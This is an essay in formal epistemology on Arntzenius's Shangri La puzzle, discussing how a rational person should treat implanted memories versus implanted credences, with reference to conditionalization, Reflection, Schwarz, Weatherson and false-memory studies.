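# Implanted Evidence and Implanted Credences: How to Reason About Beliefs You Know May Have Been Manipulated

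## The Shangri La case and the ideas needed to discuss it

Formal epistemology is the branch of philosophy that uses probability theory to study rational belief. One of its problems concerns people who know that someone may tamper with their minds. A manipulator can give a person false evidence, such as a vivid memory of a journey she never made, and leave her to draw her own conclusions, or can set her beliefs directly without giving her evidence. The question of whether a rational person should respond differently in the two cases grew out of a thought experiment in Frank Arntzenius's *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection* (2003).

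Shangri La has an ancient law that nobody may enter if they will still know, once inside, which path they took. A traveller and the guardians agree on a plan to satisfy this law. The guardians will toss a fair coin, and she will travel by the Mountains if it lands heads and by the Sea if it lands tails. If she goes by the Mountains, they will leave her memory of the journey intact. If she goes by the Sea, they will erase her memory of the journey as she enters and replace it with a memory of travelling by the Mountains. She knows all of this before she sets out.

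Suppose the coin lands heads, so the traveller goes by the Mountains. Nobody tampers with her mind, and she walks through the gate. According to Arntzenius, she should now be exactly as confident in heads as she was before the toss. This conflicts with two widely held rules about rational belief.

### Credence, evidence and two rules

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, where 1 is certainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone with credence 0.75 in a proposition should be willing to pay up to $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the proposition is true. This link between credences and bets is rough, since a person may hate betting, but it distinguishes credence from a mere feeling of conviction. If exactly one of a set of possibilities must be true, a rational person's credences in them add to 1. So a traveller with credence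 1 in heads has credence 0 in tails.

Evidence is different from credence. Wolfgang Schwarz, who has returned to Arntzenius's case several times since 2008, describes evidence in *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains* (2008) as the total information available to a person from experience, introspection and memory. "Memory" has to include apparent memory, because a traveller who came by the Sea has only a false memory of the journey. Evidence and credence can fail to match in ordinary life too. A man may firmly believe that he visited Lisbon as a child but have no image of the place, or he may have a vivid image of Lisbon but give it no weight because he knows he got it from a film.

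Conditionalization is the standard rule for changing credences in response to new evidence. When a person learns E and nothing else, her new credence in a hypothesis H should equal her old credence in H given E:

Cr₂(H) = Cr₁(H | E) = Cr₁(H and E) / Cr₁(E)

Conditionalizing on E means setting every possibility incompatible with E to zero, then multiplying the others by a common factor so that they add up to 1. For example, each face of a fair die starts at 1/6. When a person learns that the die landed on an even number, 1, 3 and 5 go to zero, and 2, 4 and 6 go up to 1/3 each. A possibility already at zero stays at zero, whatever the factor. If a hypothesis has credence 1, all its alternatives are at zero, so conditionalization can never lower its credence.

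Philosophers have offered several arguments for the rule, including one by Hilary Greaves and David Wallace that Schwarz (2025) restates in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*. Greaves and Wallace proved that conditionalizing has the highest expected accuracy, or closeness to the truth, of all the ways of updating open to a person, as judged by her old credences. The proof is about idealized agents, and Schwarz adds that the rule requires perfect memory.

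Reflection, a principle due to Bas van Fraassen, concerns a person's attitude to her own future opinions. Supposing that her later credence in A will be r, her credence in A should be r:

Cr₁(A | Cr₂(A) = r) = r

A patient waiting for a test result thinks that tomorrow she is equally likely to be 0.9 confident or 0.1 confident that she has an infection. By Reflection, her credence today has to be the average of the two, 0.5. If it were 0.8, she would expect to be less confident tomorrow, when she is better informed, and she would have no good reason to wait until then to lower her credence.

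### From 1/2 to 1 and back

Before the toss, the traveller's credence in heads is 1/2, because she knows that the coin is fair. Once she has seen it land heads and has set off among the mountains, her credence is 1. The third figure, for the time after she arrives, is the contested one. Arntzenius says that it should be 1/2 again, and Schwarz remarked in 2008 that this seemed to have convinced everybody in the literature. The argument is short, and it helps to spell out its steps:

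1. The traveller arrives with Mountain memories, and she knows that she would have had them whichever way the coin fell.
2. Evidence that she was bound to have either way supports neither heads nor tails.
3. The only other relevant information she has is that the coin was fair.
4. Her credence on arrival should be whatever the information she has on arrival supports.
5. So her credence in heads should be 1/2.

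If heads and tails start at 1/2 each, and Mountain memories have probability 1 on either outcome, then the probability of heads given those memories is (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1), which is 1/2. The case does not depend on a device that always works. Arntzenius notes that one could put memory devices at the end of both paths and let each work only with a certain chance. Suppose a Mountain traveller ends up with Mountain memories nine times in ten, and a Sea traveller three times in ten. Someone who arrives with Mountain memories should then have credence 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75 in heads. Even a traveller who came by the Mountains would have to lower their credence in heads from 1 to 0.75.

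Arntzenius leaves the fourth step unstated, going straight from the traveller's information to what she should believe. Schwarz supplied the missing premise, named it the Present Evidence Principle and rejected it, holding that the Mountain traveller may stay certain of her path. The law of Shangri La cannot replace this premise. Arntzenius describes the plan as satisfying the law, and the plan would fail if the Mountain traveller still knew her path, but stipulating that the plan works gives *her* no reason to become unsure. If the reasoning behind the plan is bad, the guardians should not have let her in.

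But if Arntzenius is right that the traveller's credence in heads should be 1/2 once she passes the gate, she has to violate conditionalization. On the road, her credence in tails is zero. At the gate she learns E, roughly that she is now in Shangri La with Mountain memories. Her old credence in "tails and E" cannot be greater than her old credence in tails, so it is also zero. Her old credence in heads given E is therefore 1, and conditionalizing on E would keep her credence in heads at 1.

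The problem arises even when the traveller's credence is not extreme. Suppose she is only 0.99 confident on the road, perhaps because she allows that the guardians could have painted the scenery. She expects to have Mountain memories whichever path she takes, so conditionalizing on them gives 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01), and she stays at 0.99. The problem also arises without memory loss. Conditionalization is a rule for agents who forget nothing, and the Mountain traveller has forgotten nothing. On Arntzenius's view, her credence falls only because she knows what the guardians *would* have done to her if the coin had landed tails.

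The conflict with Reflection starts earlier, while she is still on the road. If she accepts Arntzenius's reasoning, she can work out that her credence in heads will be 1/2 once she is inside. Reflection says that her credence in heads now, given that it will be 1/2 later, should be 1/2. But she is already certain that it will be 1/2 later, so her credence given that supposition is the same as her current credence, which is 1. There was no conflict before the toss, because her credence was 1/2 and she expected it to be 1/2 later. The conflict appears when she learns her path, because she then has information that she expects to give up later. Failures of this kind have led to corrected forms of the principle, including the one in Rachael Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* (2009).

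In conversation with Arntzenius, van Fraassen suggested that the traveller should violate conditionalization but not Reflection. On arrival, her credence in heads should become completely vague, with no definite value. Arntzenius replied by imagining two companions in a car. Traveller A never looks out of the window, so the memory device does not operate on her, and she keeps credence 1/2 in heads all the way. Traveller B looks out. If van Fraassen is right, B must arrive with a completely vague credence merely because she looked, while A arrives with a precise one. Arntzenius finds this odd, because the two end up in exactly the same epistemic position.

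This works well against vagueness but is weaker as an argument for 1/2, because it assumes that A and B are in the same position at the end. Their present information about the coin may be equally uninformative, but B once saw which way they were going and A never did. The unstated fourth step settles whether that difference still matters after arrival.

Arntzenius also makes a weaker claim for readers who doubt some of his figures. If it is even *permissible* for a rational person's credences to become more spread out over time when that person could have had duplicate experiences, then rational people can violate both rules. In the paper's four other puzzles, which include the Sleeping Beauty problem and a prisoner who has no clock, the problems for these rules come mainly from uncertainty about the time or about who and where one is.

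### The traveller who came by the Sea

Arntzenius asks what the traveller should believe after going by the Mountains. If his argument is sound, it seems to apply also when the coin lands tails and she goes by the Sea. On the road her credence in heads is 0, but she arrives with the same apparent memories and the same knowledge of the setup as if she had gone by the Mountains, so her credence should also become 1/2. On either route, then, she starts out certain of how the coin actually landed and ends up with a credence of 1/2.

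The Sea traveller is a harder case than the Mountain traveller for anyone who doubts the fourth step, partly because it is unclear in the story what the guardians replace. Someone's "memory" of a journey can mean the images that come to mind or the belief that the journey took place, and people usually mean both. Schwarz distinguished the two in *What if I went by the Sea?* (2008).

On one reading, the guardians replace only the traveller's evidence. As she steps through the gate, she begins to have vivid images of mountains, and it feels to her as if she firmly believes that she came that way. The guardians have to implant this feeling too, because otherwise she could introspect, find herself convinced that she came by the Sea, and know that the images were fake. But her actual credence in heads is still 0, and if someone offered her a bet at this moment, she would bet on the Sea.

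Schwarz thinks she should leave her credence where it is. His reason, given in *Shangri La Variations* (2022), is that something is evidence for a hypothesis only if it is more likely given the hypothesis than given its negation. She knew on the road that she would have the mountain images even if she came by the Sea, so they are not evidence against the Sea. Conditionalization gives the same result, since her credence in the Sea starts at 0 and she learns nothing that could raise it.

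On the other reading, the guardians also replace her credence. Just before she enters, they make her nearly certain that she came by the Mountains. Suppose she follows the same policy as before and changes her mind only when she receives relevant evidence. After she goes through the gate, she has the mountain images she would have had on either path. She finds nothing in them that bears on which path she took, so she goes on believing that she came by the Mountains. The policy now preserves a false belief instead of a true one, as it did on the first reading. Conditionalization doesn't help either, because it is a rule for getting from old credences to new ones, and at the gate it starts from the credence the guardians implanted.

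So the traveller's credence in heads should be 0 if the guardians replaced only her evidence and near 1 if they also replaced her belief, even though her road, the images in her head and the rule she follows are the same in both cases. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (2025), Schwarz still distinguishes implanted memory experiences from an implanted strong belief. Arntzenius writes that a memory of one journey replaces a memory of the other, which fits both readings. He did not need to choose between them, because his argument concerns a traveller whose mind the guardians leave alone.

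## What a manipulation can change

The guardians can do three things to a traveller who comes by the Sea. They can implant evidence, giving her apparent memories and other experiences of a mountain journey but leaving her credences alone. If her beliefs change afterwards, it is because she responds to those experiences. They can implant a credence, giving her the same experiences and also setting her credence in heads, say to 0.99. Or they can reset her, putting her into the state she would have been in at that moment if the coin had landed heads. She then has the credence she would have had as a Mountain traveller, rather than one the guardians picked, and nothing she saw on the coast affects it.

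The first two are the readings of the story from *What if I went by the Sea?* The reset comes from Schwarz's example about hidden treasure in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*.

Let c(M) and c(S) be a traveller's credence in heads inside Shangri La after a Mountain journey and a Sea journey, respectively. If the guardians only implant evidence, c(M) and c(S) can be as far apart as 1 and 0. If they implant a credence, c(S) starts from the number they chose, which may differ a little from c(M), and she may be able to use the difference as a clue. If they reset her, c(S) = c(M), whatever rule she follows for changing her mind. In the Sleeping Beauty paper, Schwarz calls an update disposition (a standing tendency that determines how someone's credences change in each situation) *available* only if it yields the same credences in situations whose differences the person's cognitive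 system is insensitive to. So after a reset, no available disposition gives Sea travellers and Mountain travellers different credences about the coin.

Schwarz's *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem* mentions milder resets that change only some of a person's beliefs. In Shangri La, the guardians could let the traveller remember her name and keep her opinion of the food, but they would have to remove any belief from which she could work out her route, such as the belief that she smelled seaweed this morning.

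### One Sea traveller, three manipulations

Suppose the coin lands tails. On the last stretch of the coast road, before the guardians act, the traveller remembers the ocean and has credence 0 in heads. The table below shows her credences in heads, with "at the gate" meaning the moment after the guardians have acted but before she has responded. What she believes just after that depends on how she reasons. She might follow the conservative principle, on which a belief should not change in response to information that one rationally regarded as irrelevant to it beforehand, or she might follow the Present Evidence Principle and go only by the evidence she has inside. That evidence is the same in every row: Mountain memories, a feeling of conviction and her knowledge of the setup.

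| Manipulation | Just before the gate | At the gate | Just after, conservative principle | Just after, Present Evidence Principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted evidence | Sea memories, 0 | Mountain memories, 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Implanted credence | Sea memories, 0 | Mountain memories, 0.99 | 0.99 | 1/2 |
| Reset | Sea memories, 0 | Mountain memories, 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Someone who goes by present evidence alone ends up with a credence of 1/2 whichever of these things the guardians did. The distinction matters only if what she believed a moment ago affects what she should believe now. The conservative figure for the reset applies the principle more simply than Schwarz would for someone who knows that she may be reset. In the treasure case, he recommends updating as if one had learned nothing.

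The 1 in the reset row is copied from the Mountain traveller's credence, so it depends on the traveller's own dispositions. If she were disposed to become sure of the Sea on reaching the gate, whatever she had seen, the reset would leave that disposition in place. She would then arrive sure of the Sea, but be right only by luck. A reset also makes sense only if there is a fact about what she would have believed after a Mountain journey, which Schwarz explicitly assumes.

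Published cases often leave open which manipulation has taken place. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake someone on Monday and, if a coin lands tails, wake her again on Tuesday with every trace of Monday gone. Schwarz points out that some authors say only that her memory of Monday is "erased", or that she cannot distinguish the two awakenings, or that she has the same total evidence on both. These descriptions don't determine what she believes on Tuesday without a further premise linking memory or evidence to belief, and he finds such premises questionable. Resetting her whole internal state does determine what she believes, since a different belief would presumably require some difference in that state.

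### Seeming to believe and believing

Implanted evidence is harder to distinguish from an implanted credence when the evidence includes the feeling of strongly believing that she came by the Mountains. If someone at the gate asks what she believes, she will presumably say that she came that way. By stipulation, her credence in heads is still 0, but it is unclear what makes that true.

Psychologists have good evidence for a related distinction, between remembering an event and believing that it happened. The child psychologist Jean Piaget had a vivid memory of an attempt to kidnap him as a small child. Years later he learned that his nanny had invented the story, but he could still "remember" it. Clark, Nash and colleagues (2012), in *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, set out to produce such memories in a laboratory. They filmed twenty volunteers copying simple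 actions, such as saluting or rubbing a table. Two days later the volunteers watched a doctored video suggesting that they had also performed two other actions. They rated on an eight-point scale how strongly they remembered performing each action and how strongly they believed they had. About four hours after that, the researchers told them which clips were fake and asked for both ratings again.

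After the debriefing, the average belief rating for the fake actions fell from 5.93 to 2.63, about the same as the 2.83 for control actions that the volunteers had not performed and the video had not suggested. The average memory rating fell less, from 5.78 to 3.73, and stayed clearly above the 2.55 for the control actions. The memory rating for a fake action was now higher than the belief rating 42.5% of the time.

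People can also believe that an event happened without remembering it. *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust* (2025) gives the example of people who are sure they had a first birthday party but remember nothing of it. It also cites work showing that how plausible people found an event predicted how firmly they believed in it, while features associated with strong recollection, such as perceptual detail and emotional intensity, did not.

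So people can keep a vivid apparent memory and stop believing it, as Schwarz thinks the Sea traveller should do with her mountain images. But this result doesn't separate belief from the feeling of conviction, because Clark and colleagues measured belief by asking people what they believed. A traveller with an implanted feeling of conviction would give a high rating, just like someone who really had the belief. The researchers also didn't set anyone's beliefs directly. They showed the volunteers false evidence, the doctored video, and the volunteers responded to it.

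Frise and McCain (2020), in *Forgetting memory skepticism*, use "memory beliefs" for beliefs whose contents we seem to remember, including any belief that we would ordinarily describe as stored in memory. They treat whether the memory is genuine as a separate question. In this sense, a traveller with implanted evidence still has a memory belief that she came by the Sea, because she has kept that belief from her journey, though no images of the coast accompany it. She has no memory belief that she came by the Mountains, however vivid her images of them are, because she doesn't believe she came that way. If the guardians implant the credence as well, she does have that memory belief, but the memory is only apparent.

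We can explain what the traveller's belief in the Sea consists in by looking at what beliefs do. In *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*, Schwarz imagines simple robots that pick up tennis balls and put them into baskets. Each has a register that stores where the balls and baskets are and determines how the robot moves. The robots cannot sense their own internal states. If the register's contents count as beliefs at all, it is because of how they guide the robot, since it has no feeling of believing anything. Schwarz does not present this as a theory of belief, but it suggests some tests for the traveller.

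A manipulation can change how the traveller bets. Suppose someone at the gate sells tickets that pay $100 if the coin landed tails. With credence 0 in heads, she should be willing to pay almost the full $100. With an implanted credence of 0.99 in heads, she should pay no more than $1. The manipulation can also change her plans and inferences. When she notices that she left her purse at the last inn, she will go back along the coast if she believes she came by the Sea, but up into the hills if the guardians have changed her belief. When a guard mentions that the lighthouse on the coast road was on fire that day, she will conclude that she walked past the burning lighthouse if she believes she came by the Sea, but that she missed it if her belief has been changed.

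Some empirical evidence supports testing belief by what people do. *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024), a study of whether researchers can undo the false memories they create, cites earlier research as strong evidence that belief in an event, rather than memory itself, determines behaviour. One of its examples is an adult who can still "remember" Santa Claus coming down the chimney but is unlikely to wait up for him next Christmas.

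None of the tests is perfect. As Schwarz notes in *What if I went by the Sea?*, a traveller might be certain that she came by the Mountains and still refuse to bet much on it. This could happen if she follows evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what one would expect given that one performs it. She knows that she would make the same bet in the cases where she came by the Sea and the guardians implanted her belief. It is disputed whether credences and betting odds can differ in this way. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz rejects the suggestion that they do in cases like Sleeping Beauty. Inference may be the safest test here, because concluding that one missed the burning lighthouse is not a choice with a payoff.

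A further difficulty is that the traveller may ask herself what she believes when she sees the tickets, and the implanted feeling will suggest the answer "Mountains". If she bets on that answer, the feeling is guiding her action as a belief would. So the betting test identifies her belief in the Sea only if her actions, like the robot's movements, depend directly on what she believes and not on her opinion *about* what she believes.

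The guardians could also make her bet, plan and infer as if she had come by the Mountains. It is then hard to see in what sense she still believes she came by the Sea, and it would be better to say that they have implanted a credence. In a mixed case, she might look for her purse on the coast and yet conclude that she missed the fire, and perhaps no single number then describes her credence in heads. The boundary is therefore vague, but there are clear cases on either side.

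Evidence is also easier to separate from belief for remembered journeys than for remembered facts. In *On Seeming to Remember*, Teroni notes that philosophers and psychologists often distinguish memory of episodes from memory of propositions, such as that Caesar was murdered, and that it is disputed whether "seemings" play any role in propositional memory. Suppose the guardians wanted to implant evidence that Caesar died in bed without changing the traveller's belief. They would have no remembered scene to implant, and although they could give her a strong inclination to judge that he died in bed, that is already close to believing it.

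### When a belief is also evidence

Schwarz counts such an inclination as evidence. In *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*, he says he has forgotten how he came to believe that carbon has atomic number 6. He is still inclined to judge that it does, which he takes as evidence that he once learned it. In the 2025 paper, he makes a similar point about someone who heard from a biologist that frogs have three livers and has forgotten the conversation. If she generally forms beliefs about animal anatomy on good evidence, her belief suggests that she once had good evidence for it.

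An implanted credence therefore usually brings implanted evidence with it. Suppose the guardians set the traveller's credence in heads to 0.99 but give her no mountain images. When she introspects, she will find that she is nearly sure she came by the Mountains. Ordinarily this would be some reason to think that she did. In Shangri La it is only weak evidence, because she knows she would feel about as sure if she had come by the Sea. Minds that cannot introspect are an exception. If someone tampers with the register of a robot that cannot introspect, the information that guides the robot changes, but the robot gets no new evidence about itself.

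The guardians can implant images and a feeling of conviction in a traveller while her credence in what she seems to remember stays at 0. A traveller who had never heard of the guardians would soon believe these apparent memories, but she would do so by responding to her evidence.

A reader who commented on the robot example asked why the information in the register doesn't itself count as present evidence. If it does, and a person's stored beliefs do too, then implanting a credence is just another way of implanting evidence. But then her belief that she came by the Mountains would be evidence that she did, simply because she had it, and her evidence would support whatever the guardians implanted. Schwarz's definition avoids this by restricting evidence to what experience, introspection and memory make available. She can tell by introspection that she is convinced, but this supports the claim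 that she came by the Mountains only to the extent that her convictions are a good guide to the truth.

Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, also rejects the idea that a person's evidence depends only on how she is now, but he appeals to her past. On his view, a fact she once knew can remain part of her evidence unless she forgets it or gets good reason to distrust her memory. The guardians can make the Sea traveller seem to remember coming by the Mountains, but they cannot implant evidence of this kind, because she never knew that she came that way.

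## When only the evidence is implanted

When the guardians implant only evidence, *What if I went by the Sea?* advises the Sea traveller to discard the mountain images and keep her earlier beliefs. Schwarz later gave the same advice as the solution to a planning problem. Suppose that on the coast road she can choose how her credences will change at the gate, and she wants them to be as accurate as possible. She knows which road she is on and which images are coming, so the best plan is to ignore the images and go on believing that she came by the Sea.

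The advice also applies to accurate memories. The Mountain traveller's images are accurate, but according to *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains* it would still be irrational for her to trust them, because she knows she would have them whichever route she had taken. On Schwarz's view, she can stay certain because she was certain on the road, not because of what she now seems to remember. So both travellers can follow the same policy of setting the images aside and keeping the belief they arrived with, and both will be right about their route.

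### How much the false memories weigh

As an illustration, let the traveller's credence in the Sea be 0.99 just before the gate. The other 0.01 covers the possibility that she is really on the mountain road and the ocean was painted scenery. Let q be the chance, as she sees it, that the guardians' swap succeeds if she came by the Sea. If she came by the Mountains, she is bound to have Mountain memories. By Bayes' theorem, once Mountain memories appear her credence in the Sea should be:

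P(Sea | Mountain memories) = 0.99q / (0.99q + 0.01)

If q is 1, this is 0.99, exactly where she started. If q is 0.5, it is about 0.98, and if q is 0.01, it is about 0.50. In terms of odds, she starts at 99 to 1 in favour of the Sea, and the appearance of Mountain memories multiplies those odds by q. A swap that always works leaves the odds unchanged, and one that works half the time halves them, which barely lowers her confidence. If the swap works less than about once in 99 attempts, she should think it more likely that she came by the Mountains and that the ocean was a fake. Schwarz's verdict therefore depends on how strongly she expected to have these memories if she came by the Sea, and does not imply that earlier beliefs always outweigh later memories.

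The q in the formula is her own estimate, not the guardians' actual success rate. Another Sea traveller with the same credence of 0.99, who has never heard of the guardians, might put the chance of suddenly acquiring a detailed false memory of the wrong journey at one in a million. When the mountain images come, her credence in the Sea should drop to about 0.0001. The device worked perfectly on both travellers and gave them the same images, but knowing about the setup keeps the first from being misled by them.

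Even a little of this knowledge helps. Suppose the traveller has heard the story about the guardians but gives it only a 10% chance of being true, whichever road she is on, and thinks that if it is false, nobody's memories ever change. Then q is in effect 0.1, and after the gate her credence in the Sea should still be about 0.91. Her credence in the story should rise from 0.10 to about 0.92, because she was almost sure that she had been looking at the ocean, and the guardians best explain why she now seems to remember something else.

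### The same likelihoods from a different starting point

Someone who holds the Present Evidence Principle can accept nearly all of this, including that Mountain memories are worthless as evidence when the swap always works and that the memories gain weight as the swap becomes less reliable. They disagree about which credence this evidence should update. They think the traveller now has only a fair coin to go on, apart from the images, so she should start from 1/2, which gives q / (1 + q).

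| Chance that the swap succeeds | Credence in the Sea, starting from 0.99 | Credence in the Sea, starting from the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

In the second row, someone who watched the waves all day ends up thinking the Mountains twice as likely as the Sea.

There is still a case for starting from the coin. If a guard asks the traveller why she believes she came by the Sea, she has nothing to cite, since she has no image of the coast and even her feeling of conviction favours the Mountains. The same worry arises for the two companions in a car from *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection* if they drive along the coast. The one who looked out arrives with a credence of 0.99 in the Sea and the other with 1/2, although neither can now produce better information about the coin.

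Schwarz accepts that a traveller can be right to hold a belief her present evidence does not support. In one of his variations, a Mountain traveller inside Shangri La keeps her true belief about the route she took but cannot introspect it. Schwarz says she still knows how she came, since the belief is true and she formed it on impeccable grounds, but she arguably has no evidence for it. The Sea traveller also formed her belief on impeccable grounds, by looking at the ocean. If her case is similar, she too has knowledge without evidence.

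One can avoid this uncomfortable description by denying that her evidence consists only of what she can now recall and introspect. Perhaps her evidence still includes what she saw on the coast and never included the mountain images.

### Evidence that stays from the past

Calling a false memory evidence could mean that the traveller's evidence includes the fact that she *seems* to remember mountains. She can hardly deny that fact, and the calculation above gives its weight. It could also mean that her evidence includes what she seems to remember, that she came by the Mountains. Timothy Williamson, whose work inspired Weatherson's view, identifies a person's evidence with what she knows. Nobody can know a falsehood, so on his view the content of a false memory is never evidence.

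Weatherson applies a similar idea to true memories. Suppose someone remembers that the Chicago White Sox won the 2005 World Series. On what he calls an indirect theory, her evidence is that she seems to remember this, and she also needs a reason to think her memory reliable. On a direct theory, the same evidence is enough by itself unless she has a reason for doubt. Weatherson defends a transmission theory, on which her evidence is that the White Sox won. She gained this evidence when she learned of the win in 2005, and her memory has preserved it since. He also thinks rational belief depends entirely on evidence.

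Shangri La seems at first to be a problem for this view. In Weatherson's version, the Mountain traveller, Hugh, wears glasses with a hidden camera, so Laurie can follow the journey on a distant screen. The guardians cannot alter Laurie's memory. If what people have seen remains part of their evidence, Hugh and Laurie seem to have the same evidence that night. Yet many philosophers think Hugh should be unsure of his route, while Laurie can surely go on believing that Hugh took the mountain path. If evidence instead consists of present apparent memories, the difference is easy to explain, because Hugh has reason to distrust his memories and Laurie does not.

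Weatherson replies with a more elaborate version of the Shangri La case. At the foot of the paths, attendants offer each traveller toast with Vegemite or Marmite. Sati, who has always preferred Vegemite, chooses it and goes by the Mountains. Nobody tampers with her mind. The priests dislike people who choose Marmite, so they toss a coin for each of them and send the losers by the Sea. When the losers arrive, the priests replace their memories of the journey with memories of the mountain path, and add false memories of having chosen Vegemite and always having preferred it. Joe, a lifelong Marmite eater, loses the toss. Inside Shangri La, he and Sati have the same apparent memories.

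If evidence depends only on a person's present state, Sati and Joe have the same evidence, and if rational belief depends only on evidence, the same beliefs are rational for both. Weatherson finds this implausible, because Sati knows that she likes Vegemite and came by the Mountains, while Joe should not be very confident of either. Their evidence must therefore differ, and since their present states are the same, the difference must come from the past. Sati has retained facts she once knew, but Joe never knew what he seems to remember.

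The weak point is the judgement about Joe. He is doing the best he can with everything he can recall, and it is natural to say he is as rational as Sati and merely unlucky. A related difficulty is the New Evil Demon problem, in which the victim of a perfect deception seems no less rational than someone who sees the world as it is. Weatherson acknowledges that his theory faces versions of this problem and leaves solving them for later work.

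He also has arguments that don't depend on Joe. His objection to the indirect theory is that people learn how reliable memory is largely from its track record, which they have to remember, so they would need to trust memory before they had any reason to. To argue against the direct theory, he describes a mathematician who uses Fermat's Little Theorem from memory as one step in a proof. The result seems to be a priori, or knowable without evidence from experience. But if the mathematician's evidence for that step is that he seems to remember the theorem, his proof rests on a contingent fact about his own mind.

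### What this means for the two travellers

Weatherson denies that Hugh can stay certain of the Mountains, even though Hugh once knew his route and has forgotten nothing. He suggests that something a person once believed can be evidence for her now only if she knew it then, has received no significant evidence against it since, and has no undefeated reason to distrust her ability to preserve it. Hugh fails the last condition because he knows that he would have false memories if a coin had landed the other way. Sati meets it. Her memories would be false only if she had grown up liking Marmite and then lost a coin toss. She would have had a reason for distrust in that life, but that does not give her one now.

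Without the fact that he came by the Mountains, Hugh's only relevant evidence is that the coin was fair, so presumably his credence should return to 1/2. Weatherson therefore reaches a conclusion close to Arntzenius's about the original case, without holding that only present evidence counts.

On the coast, the Sea traveller knew that she was travelling by the Sea. Whether she keeps this fact as evidence depends on what the setup gives her reason to distrust. If the guardians have told her only that they will alter her "memory", she should probably distrust everything she retains from the journey, including her beliefs. Her credence should then be 1/2, like Hugh's.

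But suppose they have told her that they will change her images and feelings and leave her credences alone. She then should distrust the images but has no reason to distrust the belief. Weatherson says we get retained evidence by acquiring knowledge and keeping that same mental state over time, as she has done with her belief in the Sea. So the fact that she came by the Sea can still be evidence for her, and she should stay confident of it. Schwarz reaches the same verdict, but here her belief has evidence to support it. By the same reasoning, Hugh could stay certain of the Mountains if he knew that the guardians never change credences. Weatherson does not distinguish the two kinds of manipulation, so he might not accept this extension of his view.

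### Three Chests

Schwarz objects to a simpler historical conception of evidence, on which genuine memories are evidence and merely apparent ones are not, whether or not there is reason to distrust them. On this conception, the Mountain traveller can stay certain because her memory of the mountains is genuine, and we can say that she is simply following her evidence. To show that the conception has bad results elsewhere, Schwarz describes a red, a green and a blue chest, exactly one of which contains a treasure. A woman (call her the watcher) starts with credence 1/3 in each. The experimenter opens the red chest in front of her on Monday and the green chest on Tuesday. If she sees the treasure on either day, he resets her that night to the state she would have been in if she had found the chest empty. She knows all this in advance.

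On Wednesday, wherever the treasure is, she seems to remember two empty chests. Which of these memories are genuine depends on the chest.

| Where the treasure is | What she saw | Genuine memories on Wednesday | Credence in Blue, if only genuine memories count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Red empty, green empty | Red empty, green empty | Near 1 |
| Red | Treasure in red, green empty | Green empty | 1/2 |
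| Green | Red empty, treasure in green | Red empty | 1/2 |

If the treasure is in the red chest, for example, her genuine memory of Tuesday rules out Green. She has no genuine memory of Monday, so her evidence doesn't favour either Blue or Red over the other. Her credence in Blue should therefore rise from 1/3 to 1/2, even though she saw the treasure in the red chest.

So her credence in Blue rises whatever she sees. On the first morning, she can already calculate that her expected Wednesday credence is (1/3 × 1) + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3, twice her present credence. A bookmaker can also exploit her. Before the experiment, she should be willing to pay about 67 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the treasure is not in the blue chest. On Wednesday, she should be willing to sell it back for 50 cents or less, so she loses at least about 17 cents wherever the treasure is.

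Schwarz adds that she could use the experiment to deceive herself. If she is worried about a lump in her neck, she can ask the experimenter to put the treasure in the blue chest if and only if the lump is harmless. By Wednesday she will be more confident that it is harmless, whether it is or not.

The trouble arises partly because the watcher cannot tell how much evidence she has. When the treasure is in the red chest, her evidence leaves Red open, but it also leaves open that the treasure is in the blue chest, in which case her evidence would rule Red out. This violates the principle philosophers call Negative Access: if your evidence does not establish a claim, then your evidence establishes that it does not. The principle often fails on theories that let evidence depend on more than how things seem to a person, and Schwarz notes that these failures are known to cause trouble for people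 who conditionalize on such evidence. Three Chests extends the problem to people who simply match their beliefs to their evidence.

### What a defender of historical evidence can answer

Weatherson can answer the case as it stands with his clause about distrust. On Wednesday the watcher knows that she would seem to remember two empty chests wherever the treasure was. This gives her a strong reason to distrust both memories, so neither "red was empty" nor "green was empty" is part of her evidence, and her credence in Blue stays at 1/3. Schwarz also recommends 1/3, but because her Wednesday beliefs cannot depend on what she saw.

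Schwarz anticipates a related answer, which he associates with Weatherson, that a memory counts as evidence only if it could not easily have been false. He suggests adding a law of nature, unknown to the watcher, that makes it impossible for the treasure to be anywhere but in the blue chest. Her memories of the empty chests then could not easily have been false. But this does not help against the clause about distrust, since she cannot be reassured by a law she has never heard of.

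His other suggestion, that she has good but inconclusive reasons from the start to think the treasure is in the blue chest, is harder to answer. For illustration, suppose her credences are 0.98 in Blue and 0.01 in each of the others. She then thinks there is only a 2% chance that anyone will tamper with her mind, and it is much less clear that this disqualifies her memory of the red chest. If it doesn't, and only genuine memories count, her credence in Blue will rise to nearly 1 if the treasure is there and to about 0.99 (0.98/0.99) if it is not. The rise is tiny, but she can predict it with certainty, and a bookmaker can still exploit it.

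The defender therefore has to say how large a known risk of tampering must be before a memory stops being evidence. If the threshold is above zero, someone can design a version of Three Chests with a risk just below it. If any known risk is enough, hardly any memories count as evidence, because everyone knows that memory sometimes fails.

A better answer might be that a known procedure aimed at this particular memory disqualifies it, however unlikely the procedure is to operate, while the general fallibility of memory does not. This would fit Weatherson's refusal to define reasons for distrust in terms of low probability. But it would be strange if a one-in-a-million chance of tampering disqualified a memory when an ordinary error rate of one in a hundred did not. Weatherson himself finds it puzzling that doubts about memory should matter in this way. If memory were a source of evidence,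 it would be natural to stop relying on it when it seemed unreliable. But he thinks memory mostly preserves evidence a person already has, and he leaves it to later work to explain why doubts about its reliability should take that evidence away.

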